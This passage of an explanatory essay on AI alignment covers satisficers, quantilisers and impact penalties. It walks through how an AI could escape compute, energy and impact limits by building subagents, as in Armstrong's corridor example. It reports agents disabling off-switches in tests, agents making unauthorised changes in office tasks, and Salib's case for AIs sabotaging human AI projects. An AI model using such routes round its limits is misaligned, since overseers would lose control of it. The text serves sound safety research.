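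AI has since done some of the hardest tasks in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They showed that solutions in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed becomes infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 autonomous agents did the work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They took 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost in the millions of dollars. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century of running continuously.

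The effort led to a dispute over credit, but no catastrophe. Williams reported that in November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

These results count against the broadest reading of *Without fundamental advances*, which lists proving Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a hard task. The Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, belongs on the same list. AIs built with roughly the methods the MIRI researchers criticised have now solved it without trying to take over the world.

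The results also support part of Ngo's case. The theorem-proving AI that Yudkowsky thought might be safe was a shallow system that had learned an enormous number of patterns in proofs and did not need to model the world. OpenAI and Alpöge used general-purpose models, which know a great deal about people and computers, so ignorance can't explain why these models kept to mathematics. They could probably have done some tasks outside it, which correspond to the blue cars in Yudkowsky's example.

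Yudkowsky's claim about ability also held up well, since the mathematical skill came with many others. In the debate, he said that skill at proofs would probably turn into dangerous general ability more slowly than other skills, and he did not predict that proving theorems would soon lead to disaster. He considered science more dangerous because an AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, plan experiments that affect it, and explain the results to people who may misjudge them.

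A mathematical proof also gives an AI little reason to break its limits. OpenAI supplied the computing power, so the agents didn't have to acquire any. A proof doesn't require anyone's property or consent, and deceiving a mathematician won't make a false proof pass a computer check. Burning all GPUs, by contrast, would bring an AI into conflict with the GPUs' owners. The agents that overstepped their tasks in 2026 did so during security tests, where their work involved attacking computer systems.

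The agents did not have to pursue a goal for long, either. Eighty-eight hours is less than four days, whereas the Manhattan Project took three years. Even the short-lived agents that Ngo proposed might manage that, although a large team of them could keep going much longer by passing unfinished work from one agent to the next. In the Riemann case, some of the direction came from a person, Alpöge, who guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

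The lack of a catastrophe is good evidence that today's models can safely do extremely hard work on a closed intellectual problem. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would be safe if it had to act in the world for months against opposition. A model too weak to win a conflict with humanity might behave well whatever its goals were.

### Specialised tools

Ngo's questions led to another possibility, which is to build a separate tool for each part of the job instead of a general agent. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins without needing to understand people. Ngo asked how designing molecular machines differs from predicting those shapes. Yudkowsky thought the question might be crucial. If the design work required no new kind of thinking, people could perhaps do it safely with a later version of AlphaFold. He compared such a tool to a beaver, which builds dams but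 can't learn engineering in general.

Ngo suggested comparing how much a tool's score would improve from modelling people with how much it would improve from better engineering. If the gain from modelling people were small, training would do little to favour a manipulator. Yudkowsky replied with his example of handaxes and nuclear power, in which rewards for one skill produced a very different one. He called a purely specialised designer one of the more plausible miracles that could save humanity, but did not expect it, because a general system would probably be easier to build. The mathematical results of 2026 came from general models, which fits his expectation.

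Ngo noted that human help might let less general AIs achieve much more than they could alone. People could pursue the overall goal themselves, give each specialised tool a small question and decide what to do with the answers. No tool would then need to pursue a goal larger than answering its own question.

The MIRI researchers examined a version of this idea in which an assistant does four hours' worth of research at a time and then reports to a person. To speed up alignment research 30 times, as they wanted, the person would have only eight minutes to understand each piece of work and assign the next. If the assistant forgets everything after each piece, it will spend the next four hours catching up, and it may never finish a proof that takes twelve. If it remembers, it can build up skills and make plans that last much longer than four hours. The researchers concluded that an assistant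 capable enough to help would be too capable to be safe.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the speed they asked for. If research went only three times as fast, the person would have 80 minutes per piece, enough to check a good deal of work. Whether that pace is fast enough depends on how far behind the other developers are. At that speed, a team with a six-month lead would complete only 18 months' worth of research before its rivals caught up.

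## Misaligned subagents and limits on effort

A subagent is a separate agent that an AI system builds, copies, starts or directs to do part of its work. When a system divides a large job among subagents, the system rather than people decides what each one is for. A subagent is misaligned if it does not share the goal or the limits that people intended for that system.

A subagent can have the right goal and still be misaligned. For example, an AI ordered to paint every car pink might build a second AI to do the painting but fail to give it a stopping point, so the second AI never stops.

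### Outside agents, hired workers and inner processes

The second car painter is an outside agent that the first AI builds or copies from itself. It runs independently, so it can continue after the first AI has finished. An AI can also direct a worker that already exists, such as another company's model, by sending it instructions and reading the results. Dismissing such a worker is easier than recalling an independent agent, but the worker may have no information about limits that its instructions omit.

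Training can produce something similar inside a single model. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training is a search for a model that scores well, and that the model it finds may carry out searches of its own. They called such a model a mesa-optimiser. Its goal may differ from the one its developers rewarded, as long as pursuing that goal also scored well during training. This is one case of the wider problem of subprocesses with their own goals, which MIRI traced to an agent's need to break an unfamiliar problem into smaller computations.

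A rule about which plans an AI may choose can stop it from building an outside agent or hiring a worker, because both require the AI to choose a plan. It can't prevent a goal-seeking process that training has already created inside the model, and that process may even be what applies the rule. Arbital uses "taskishness" for the stricter aim of an AI that tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation.

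### Limits that stop at the maker

Designers naturally write limits on what the AI itself does. Suppose they tell it to paint one car without leaving the garage, using at most 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity and finishing by six o'clock. It could comply by painting the car. It could also spend an hour writing a second AI and start it on a rented computer. The first AI would then have stayed in the garage, used very little electricity and finished before noon, but its instructions wouldn't limit what the second AI does, even after six o'clock.

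Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew attention to this problem in two short posts. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), he noted that subagents defeat limits on how much computing an AI may use. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he added that they also defeat limits on energy and location. He called building a powerful subagent "the ultimate convergent instrumental goal", because it would help with so many goals.

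To forbid subagents, designers must define them, and Armstrong warned that the AI could exploit any flaw in the definition by building something just outside it. A very broad definition would forbid ordinary engineering. *Mild optimization*, an Arbital article, points out that even a thermostat pushes part of its surroundings towards a chosen temperature. A definition limited to machines that plan would miss a simple device that makes paperclips and copies of itself, even though such a device could do enormous damage.

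Copying can defeat a limit even when the copies inherit it. If an AI limited to 10 kilowatt-hours makes a thousand copies of itself, each with the same limit, the copies can use 10,000 kilowatt-hours in total.

### One cauldron and no end of effort

The enchanted broom shows why an AI might want helpers for a job that looks small. Suppose it starts out 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, and each further precaution, such as another pail, halves the chance of failure. After *n* precautions, the probability of success is

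1 − 0.001 × 2⁻ⁿ

Ten precautions cut the chance of failure to about one in a million, and twenty cut it to about one in a billion. A person would lose interest long before taking that many, but a maximiser always has a reason to take another. *Mild optimization* describes the extreme case, in which the agent uses up all the energy in the universe. A single agent can't use that much energy by itself, so it needs more agents.

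Designers could penalise the broom for effort. If each precaution loses it 0.000001 of a point, the broom stops after nine, because the tenth would add slightly less than that. But if the penalty covers only the broom's own work, its first precaution could be to build a second broom that takes a thousand more. The first broom would then get near certainty while being penalised for only one precaution. The penalty must therefore also count work done by subagents, which again requires a way to recognise them. Penalties on an AI's impact run into the same difficulty.

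### Plans that are good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. Suppose the broom filling the cauldron has a threshold of 99 per cent. Carrying one more bucket gives a 99.5 per cent chance of success, while building a maximiser whose only goal is a full cauldron gives 99.9999 per cent. Both plans meet the threshold, so the rule gives the broom no reason to prefer the bucket, even though the maximiser will go on to use up every resource it can reach.

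Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this does not depend on the particular numbers. In general,

E[U | an agent maximises U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U]

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes settles for less. (The exception is a world where others punish maximisers.) So if a satisficer can reach its threshold by its own work, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser or building one, provided that this is cheap enough. When the job is complicated and the rewriting is simple, the rewriting is also the easier plan.

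The title of Armstrong's post claims more than his argument supports. Commenters pointed out that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by changing. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the requirement, but this shows only that the rule permits the change, not that it favours it. The choice then depends on something the rule leaves open, such as the order in which the AI looks through its plans. If it picks at random among plans that meet the threshold, and one in a thousand of them involves building a maximiser, it has a 63 per cent chance of building at least one over a thousand instructions. If it picks the plan that takes the least effort, it may build a second AGI to do the work, as *Mild optimization* expects a clever but lazy person would.

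A satisficer can sometimes meet its threshold only by maximising. One commenter imagined Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the nine and have an expected prize of nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser. Another commenter noted that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself, because it would commit to refusing the nine.

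A pivotal act is more like Sally's game than the cauldron. Very few plans would reach any threshold worth setting, so a satisficer would have to search almost as hard as a maximiser to find one that does.

Some of Armstrong's readers blamed his definition of a satisficer. A satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips would accept a plan with a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none, because the expected number is ten. An agent that stops counting after the ninth paperclip would reject this gamble. But if it maximises its capped score, it will, like the broom, keep working to make the ninth paperclip more certain. Armstrong had also tried requiring that the AI never let its expected score later fall below the threshold. He found that such an AI could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

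Another commenter hoped that a satisficer with many separate goals would be safer, since a plan that gave people enough of each of hundreds of things they value would probably not ruin the rest. This may be right, but listing those things is much of the work that a limited task was supposed to avoid.

A later research project, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, studies agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. With a target of 99.5 per cent, such an agent would have a reason to reject the maximiser in the cauldron example, because 99.9999 per cent overshoots the target. It might still build a second agent that takes extreme measures to hit 99.5 per cent exactly, so a target alone doesn't make the subagent's methods moderate.

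### Whether moderation survives a redesign

Satisficers lack reflective stability. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as stable in some respect if, given the chance to rewrite itself or build a successor, it will only build one that thinks the same way in that respect. A satisficer will approve of another satisficer but also of a maximiser, so its moderation is not stable. An AI that cares only about paperclips has a stable goal, because it expects a successor with other goals to make fewer paperclips.

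*Mild optimization* treats reflective stability as the main unsolved part of designing an AI that pursues a goal well enough and then stops. Such an AI could safely build another that was equally mild. Reflective stability is also a problem within the AI's own thinking, because at many points it could take the highest-ranking option as easily as a randomly chosen good one. A satisficer would avoid the problem if every step of its thinking followed a fixed procedure that never maximised, and if it built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator, but these limits would also rule out most useful work.

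In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) observed that language models of the time did not obviously have problems of this kind, so people disagreed about whether the problems had to be solved before handing intellectual work to AI. Lucassen and colleagues suggested that the problems might appear in later models that step back from a task to reconsider their priorities and that have unstable preferences, and began developing tests for both traits.

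### Sampling from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed an agent that would usually not build a maximiser even if doing so gave the best expected score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this design, the quantiliser. It starts from a trusted distribution *D* over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution (the top tenth if *q* = 0.1) and draws one action at random from that fraction. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero its choice approaches the best action in *D*.

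The design comes with a guarantee. Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action *a*. Actions below the cut have probability zero. The quantiliser divides the probability of those above it by *q*, so that the total is 1 again, and an action that straddles the cut gets less than that. For every action, therefore,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

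Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the AI imitated the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.01, it is at most 100 times as high.

This limit holds even if nobody writes down *c* or defines a subagent. If a person with the same orders would build an unlimited maximiser one time in a billion, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 will build one at most one time in ten million, whereas a satisficer has no such limit.

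Taylor also proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee of this type. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why in terms of a hypothetical adversary who chooses where the hidden harm lies. If an agent puts far more weight on one action than people do, the adversary can put all the harm there. Agents that maximise a score minus a penalty for departing from human behaviour are vulnerable to this, because they also tend to settle on one action.

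The training of language models uses a similar penalty, as a commenter noted under *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilisers. It charges for the average departure of the new model *P* from the original *D*:

Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*D*(*a*))

A model can stay close to the original on average, by this measure, and still become much more likely to take one particular action. If an action's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a ten-million-fold increase, and the other actions keep their relative probabilities, the model departs from the original by only about 0.15. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 departs by 4.6, but it never makes any action more than 100 times as likely.

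*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. A car that was meant to reach a finish line was rewarded for moving right, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for scoring the game's own points. Ordinary optimisers exploited all three scores: the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball where it would bounce forever. Quantilisers trained on human play did better than the optimisers at the intended task in every game. However, a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. None of the games allowed a player to build another agent.

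The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. MIRI argued that a quantiliser would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so was "bizarre" under that distribution. That was a reasonable expectation in 2015, but people now routinely start AI agents, as OpenAI did with 10,000 of them for the Navier–Stokes problem. A distribution based on what engineers do now would include a great deal of delegation to AIs whose goals people do not always know.

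MIRI also noted that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/*q* compounds. An AI that quantilises each of ten steps separately, with *q* = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of ten steps up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. It could then build a maximiser from steps that each look ordinary. Sampling a whole plan at once avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

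### When the needed plan is rarer than disaster

For a pivotal act, a distribution over whole plans would have to contain one that works. Let *s* be the probability that a plan from the trusted distribution succeeds, and *h* the probability that it causes a catastrophe. The same inequality limits both:

chance of success ≤ *s*/*q*

chance of catastrophe ≤ *h*/*q*

Suppose that one plan in a trillion would stop every dangerous AI project, and one in a billion would cause a catastrophe. With *q* at one in a million, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a thousand, but the chance of success is at most one in a million. To get an even chance of success, the designers must set *q* to two in a trillion or less. The limit on the chance of catastrophe is then 500 or more, which has no effect because no probability exceeds 1.

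Guaranteeing at least even odds of success and at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe requires *h* to be no more than a fiftieth of *s*. This means successful plans must be at least 50 times as common as catastrophic ones among the things people already do. That is surely true for filling a cauldron, but there is no reason to expect it for a task that nobody has ever managed.

Even with an empty bound, the quantiliser may avoid catastrophe, because catastrophic plans may score badly and fall below the cut. But the score measures only whether the AI completes the task, and building an unlimited AI to complete it may score very well. If *q* equals *s* and the successful plans rank highest, the quantiliser draws only from those plans, in their original proportions. Its chance of catastrophe is then the share of successful plans that are catastrophic. If most of the people who could stop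 every AI project would do it by building an AI they couldn't control, the quantiliser would probably do the same.

Carey left open whether quantilisers could perform any pivotal task. One condition for this was that people put everything important into either the score or their demonstrations. Another was that the AI not make enormous but unseen benefits rarer, a loss that the bound on harm does not cover. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. Carey found this somewhat reassuring because imitation can be very fast, as in brain emulation. Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers would be such imitators, but someone would first have to build the machine that uploads them, and no human has demonstrated how to do that.

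### Whether an AI would trust what it builds

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that even without rules from people, an AI would have a reason not to build a more capable one, because the new AI would threaten its maker just as it threatens people. For example, if a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel, the stronger AI may dismantle the computers its maker runs on for their steel and resist any attempt to stop it.

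Giving the new AI the same goal may not help. If each AI gets credit only for its own paperclips, they compete. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, because developers have to reward an AI for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere. Even an exact copy with such a goal could become a rival.

The maker might connect both AIs to a single shared reward, but training could still give them different goals. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key let the AI open more chests. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key, including those it didn't need. In the same way, the first AI might have learned to value bending metal into paperclips, while a better successor learns to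 value casting them. The first AI would then see its successor as a failure, however many paperclips the successor made.

An AI could try to avoid this by improving itself in small steps and turning back if its goals began to change. Salib answered that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals, so it would not turn back. The original AI would have to predict the change, which he doubted it could do without a reliable way to read goals from its own parameters.

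Salib concludes that an AI would need three abilities to improve itself safely: seeing the danger, building a better AI and aligning it. He expects AIs to gain them in that order, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, very few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability should therefore hold back from improving itself until it has solved alignment, which gives people a chance to solve it first. Salib also suggests that several such AIs might cooperate to stop people from building stronger ones by corrupting data, planting bugs and damaging hardware, which could amount to a pivotal act that no human ordered.

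This argument is strongest for an AI with open-ended goals, which has much more to lose than a task-directed AI if its successor disobeys. If the broom's only goal is for the cauldron to be full at 1 pm, a second AI that fills it on time and floods the valley at 2 pm does not interfere with that goal. If the broom needs only a 99 per cent chance of success, it may even accept a second AI that has a 0.5 per cent chance of turning against it before 1 pm and otherwise always succeeds. The risk to its own goal deters an AI from building another, but that goal may leave out limits that the people who gave the order care about.

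Salib's argument also concerns successors more capable than their makers, but a subagent can cause trouble without being more capable. A weak machine that copies itself would not threaten an AI that could easily destroy it, provided the AI was still running and still had a reason to do so.

An AI that sees the danger can also misjudge whether it has solved the problem. UK AISI argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. Much of this research has no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. An AI that relied on such research to vet its own successor could approve a misaligned one in good faith.

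Salib predicted that progress would plateau once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". By late 2026 there was no sign of a plateau, and METR estimated that AI was probably already speeding up work on its successors. Salib's prediction excluded tool-like systems that improve AI because people direct them to, so this does not refute it. But most of the AI that helps build its successors today does so on a developer's orders, and a developer whose model refused the work could train another that would do it.

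## Limits on impact and how a second agent escapes them

An AI that floods the workshop to fill a cauldron changes the world far more than one that carries a bucket. Designers try to use that difference by adding an impact penalty, which subtracts points from the AI's score on an ordinary task in proportion to how much it changes the world or its own power. They hope that "large effect" is easier to define than "bad effect".

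Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered an AI with orders to filter spam from one account. A powerful enough AI could do this by shutting down the internet. Its designers could forbid that, but their list of prohibitions would have to keep growing as the AI became more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein instead gave the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

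where *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the AI's impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*, so the AI can't make up for an enormous impact with an enormous score.

Limiting an AI's impact still depends partly on human values, because someone has to choose which changes count, though this is easier than deciding which changes are good. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe an AI that realises it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means the amount of matter displaced, killing everyone would have a negligible impact by comparison.

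### The world without the AI's action

An agent's impact is the difference between the actual world and a baseline that designers must choose. They usually choose the world that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, but that world can be defined in several ways.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested different baselines for measuring side effects in small simulated worlds in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, a robot has to cross a sushi restaurant. If the baseline is the world as the robot found it, a customer eating a dish counts as an irreversible change, so the robot takes the dish off the conveyor belt to stop the customer eating it.

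A baseline in which the robot never acted solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But it causes another problem when a robot is rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as impact. To cancel that impact, the robot takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to be smashed.

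*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a stepwise baseline. On each turn, the agent compares acting with waiting for that one turn, given everything it has already done. The robot is then penalized once for moving the vase and not again for leaving it safe. This baseline is also flawed when waiting is dangerous. If a self-driving car is entering a bend, doing nothing means crashing, so the car would compare steering with a crash.

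### Three measures of impact

Armstrong and Levinstein called one of their measures "twenty billion questions". It describes the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *X* means that someone switched the AI on, and *v* is a possible set of answers, the impact is

R = max over *v* of |P(*v* | *X*) − P(*v* | not *X*)|

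An AI could hardly start taking over the world without disturbing some of those answers.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures which states of the world the agent can still bring about. Let reach(*x*, *z*) be close to 1 if the agent can get quickly from state *x* to state *z*, and 0 if it never can. For an actual state *s*, a baseline state *b* and *N* possible states, the penalty is

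(1/*N*) Σ max(reach(*b*, *z*) − reach(*s*, *z*), 0)

where the sum runs over every state *z*. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. Breaking a hundred vases puts far more states out of reach and so costs more.

The third measure is attainable utility preservation. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Alex Turner explained that it starts with a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and subtracts a penalty for changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The formula is

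R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Here *R* is the task reward, *a* is an action, ∅ means doing nothing and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could score on the *i*th other goal after taking action *a*. Suppose an agent that waits could score 4, 3 and 3 on three other goals, and that breaking a tool would lower the second score to 1. The scores change by a total of 2, and their total after waiting is 10, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 2/10, or about 0.13 points.

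The formula penalises gains as well as losses. If people are about to switch an agent off, doing nothing would reduce all its future scores to zero, so escaping counts as a gain. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage escaping.

The other goals can be random. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, without anyone telling the agent what a side effect was. But the version that learned by trial and error still disabled its off-switch, because the effect of doing so came too late for a one-turn comparison. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later got good results with a single random goal in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. No agent in these tests escaped the penalty by building another agent.

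### A corridor with teleporters

In February 2020, Armstrong published a series of posts on how an agent could use a second agent to escape limits on its impact. His simplest example is in *Appendix*. A robot, A, stands in a long corridor and earns 1 point when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters, and any robot that enters an alcove can teleport anywhere from then on. This ability represents becoming very powerful.

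To keep A away from the teleporters, its designers use attainable utility preservation with one other goal, which is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. The sooner A could reach the button, the more power it counts as having.

Suppose, ignoring the scaling in the formula, that each turn of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. A starts two moves from a teleporter, so it could be on the red button in three turns, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving one step closer would raise this to 0.81, and moving one step away would lower it to 0.656. If the penalty's weight is high, A avoids both changes by staying exactly two moves from a teleporter as it zigzags down the corridor. With the blue button 30 moves away, its reward is worth 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04.

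Now suppose A can build a second robot, B, from parts lying next to it.

1. A spends five turns assembling B without leaving its square. It could still reach the red button in three turns, exactly as if it had waited, so its measured power stays at 0.729 and the penalty is zero.
2. A programs B to pursue the blue-button reward by any means, with one exception. If A ever heads for the red button, B must help or hinder it just enough to keep A's measured power the same.
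3. A switches B on and does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline compares what A does with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero whatever B does.
4. B takes two moves to reach a teleporter, then jumps to the blue button on the eighth turn. The reward is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, ten times what A would get by walking.

B now has the power that the designers wanted to prevent and can acquire more, while A never becomes more powerful by the official measure.

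Designers can extend the comparison further ahead, for example by measuring what A could achieve after following some standard behaviour for several turns. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong gave B a program that defeats this as well. B preserves A's measured ability as long as A follows the standard behaviour, but may do anything once A departs from it, which A does by standing still. The trick fails if the standard behaviour is to stand still, but the comparison then becomes much the same as one with a world where A never acted.

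### Which penalties a subagent undermines

Armstrong's results depend on both the measure and the baseline:

| Measure | Does a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Does a subagent defeat it if the baseline is a world where the agent never acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes | Mostly |

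Twenty billion questions measures changes in the world, so with the second baseline it makes no difference whether A or B disturbs the Shanghai stock exchange. The other two measure what A can do. Armstrong's general rule for such measures is that a subagent can undermine a limit on gaining power but not a limit on losing it.

The reason is that two cooperating robots can do at least as much as one:

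power of A and B together ≥ power of A

If A alone has the minimum power the penalty requires, A and the second agent together must have it too. But together they may far exceed a maximum that A alone stays under. Armstrong would have preferred the opposite result, since people worry much more about an AI becoming too strong than too weak.

The second baseline still restricts B somewhat. If B were on its way to the red button, A could get there just by waiting, so A's measured power would rise. B must therefore avoid pressing the button, although it may become able to press it at any time. The restriction has weakened from a ban on having a power to a ban on using it. Armstrong compared this to keeping very little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card.

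To escape the penalty, A must also give up some control over B. If B obeyed every order, A could reach the red button by shouting "go there", and B's power would count as A's. A penalty meant to make one agent safe can thus favour building another that does not obey its maker.

Adding B's power to A's would fix this if designers could say what B is. But B might be a boulder that A sets rolling towards the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could do if it chose. A reader suggested removing the comparison with inaction from the formula. That would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the other goals, since the formula does not distinguish people from subagents.

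Armstrong thought subagents were only the clearest case of a wider problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own options. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it.

### Turner's reply

Turner considered the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power to be the main open problem in impact measurement. A few days after Armstrong's summary, Turner proposed measuring power by the agent's own task reward instead of by other goals. An agent usually gains power in order to do better at its own goal, so it cannot benefit from that power without changing its ability to achieve that goal.

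Let V_R(*s*) be the most task reward the agent could collect from state *s*, and let E[V_R | *a*] be its expected value after action *a*. After several refinements, Turner's penalty was

λ × max(E[V_R | *a*] − E[V_R | ∅], 0) / (V_R(*s*) − Q_R(*s*, ∅))

The top line counts only gains in power. The bottom line is what the agent loses by waiting one turn, and it keeps the penalty from fading away when the agent is already very powerful. Turner's argument rests on the inequality

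V_R(*s*) ≥ V_AUP(*s*) for every state *s*

where V_AUP is the most the agent could collect after penalties. This holds because the penalty only ever subtracts. If the agent never becomes much better at earning the task reward, it can't become much better at earning the penalised reward either.

In a test with an off-switch, the original learning agent disabled the switch at any weight up to 1. Turner's new agent did so only at weights up to 0.125.

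The inequality is correct, but A can still use B to escape the penalty, because the penalty depends on a comparison with doing nothing. Armstrong pointed out that A can make building and waiting look equally good. Suppose A could finish B on turn 10. It programs B to hold both robots back for one turn if A finishes on time, and to start immediately if A finishes on turn 11. Either way, B starts work on turn 11, so continuing to build gives A no measured advantage over pausing. Once B is running, A does nothing and avoids all later penalties. Turner largely agreed, though he expected a better baseline to solve the problem, as design changes had solved earlier ones.

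Critics on the forum also objected that the new penalty would not stop a robot from breaking a vase as it crossed a room, because breaking the vase does not make the robot better at crossing rooms. They doubted that any weight on the penalty would make an agent put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. As the weight fell, the agent might switch straight from doing nothing to taking over.

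One response is to combine the penalty with other safeguards. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks attainable utility preservation fourth of five goals in strict order of priority, below deference to people, access to the off-switch and truthfulness, and above the task. The design still uses the stepwise baseline. Requiring the agent to wait for approval before building B might prevent Armstrong's trick, but only because a person can refuse.

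### Permissions for language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents more often measures whether a user permitted an action than how large its effect was. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of changes the user had authorised, and a program counted every change the model made that was not on the list. For instance, a model might cancel one meeting as asked and then cancel the whole series.

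The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5.5 per cent of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9 per cent, although both completed most of the tasks. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking 38.8 per cent of the time, despite instructions to ask. A policy requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

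These figures measure obedience rather than harm, since an unrequested comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. The overall rate falls to 7.6 per cent if we include only changes visible outside the workplace. Newer versions have also replaced several of the models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Other safeguards work from outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each action only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse and comes closest to the idea behind relative reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty by having weaker overseers compare each action with a cautious default and raising the penalty's weight after each bad outcome. This method suits an agent that makes many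 small decisions, but a pivotal act may not allow a second try.

Permissions avoid the need to define a large effect, and a rule against starting other agents would block step 3 in the corridor. But someone has to write the list of permitted changes, which is easy for a calendar and much harder for a task whose steps nobody knows yet.

### Whether a low-impact AI could perform a pivotal act

A pivotal act has a very large impact by definition. Armstrong and Levinstein faced the same difficulty in their example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People want an AI to aim a laser at the asteroid, but a low-impact AI won't do it, because saving the Earth changes the future enormously.

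The choice of baseline can make this worse. Suppose the baseline is the world without the pivotal act, and in that world someone builds an AI that kills everyone. Every survivor then counts as impact, so the agent, like the robot with the vase, would have an incentive to collect its reward and then restore the danger.

Designers could lower the weight of the penalty until the AI is willing to act. Whether this is safe depends on how much more impact a catastrophe has than the plan they want. Suppose a plan's score is its chance of success minus λ times its impact, and doing nothing scores zero:

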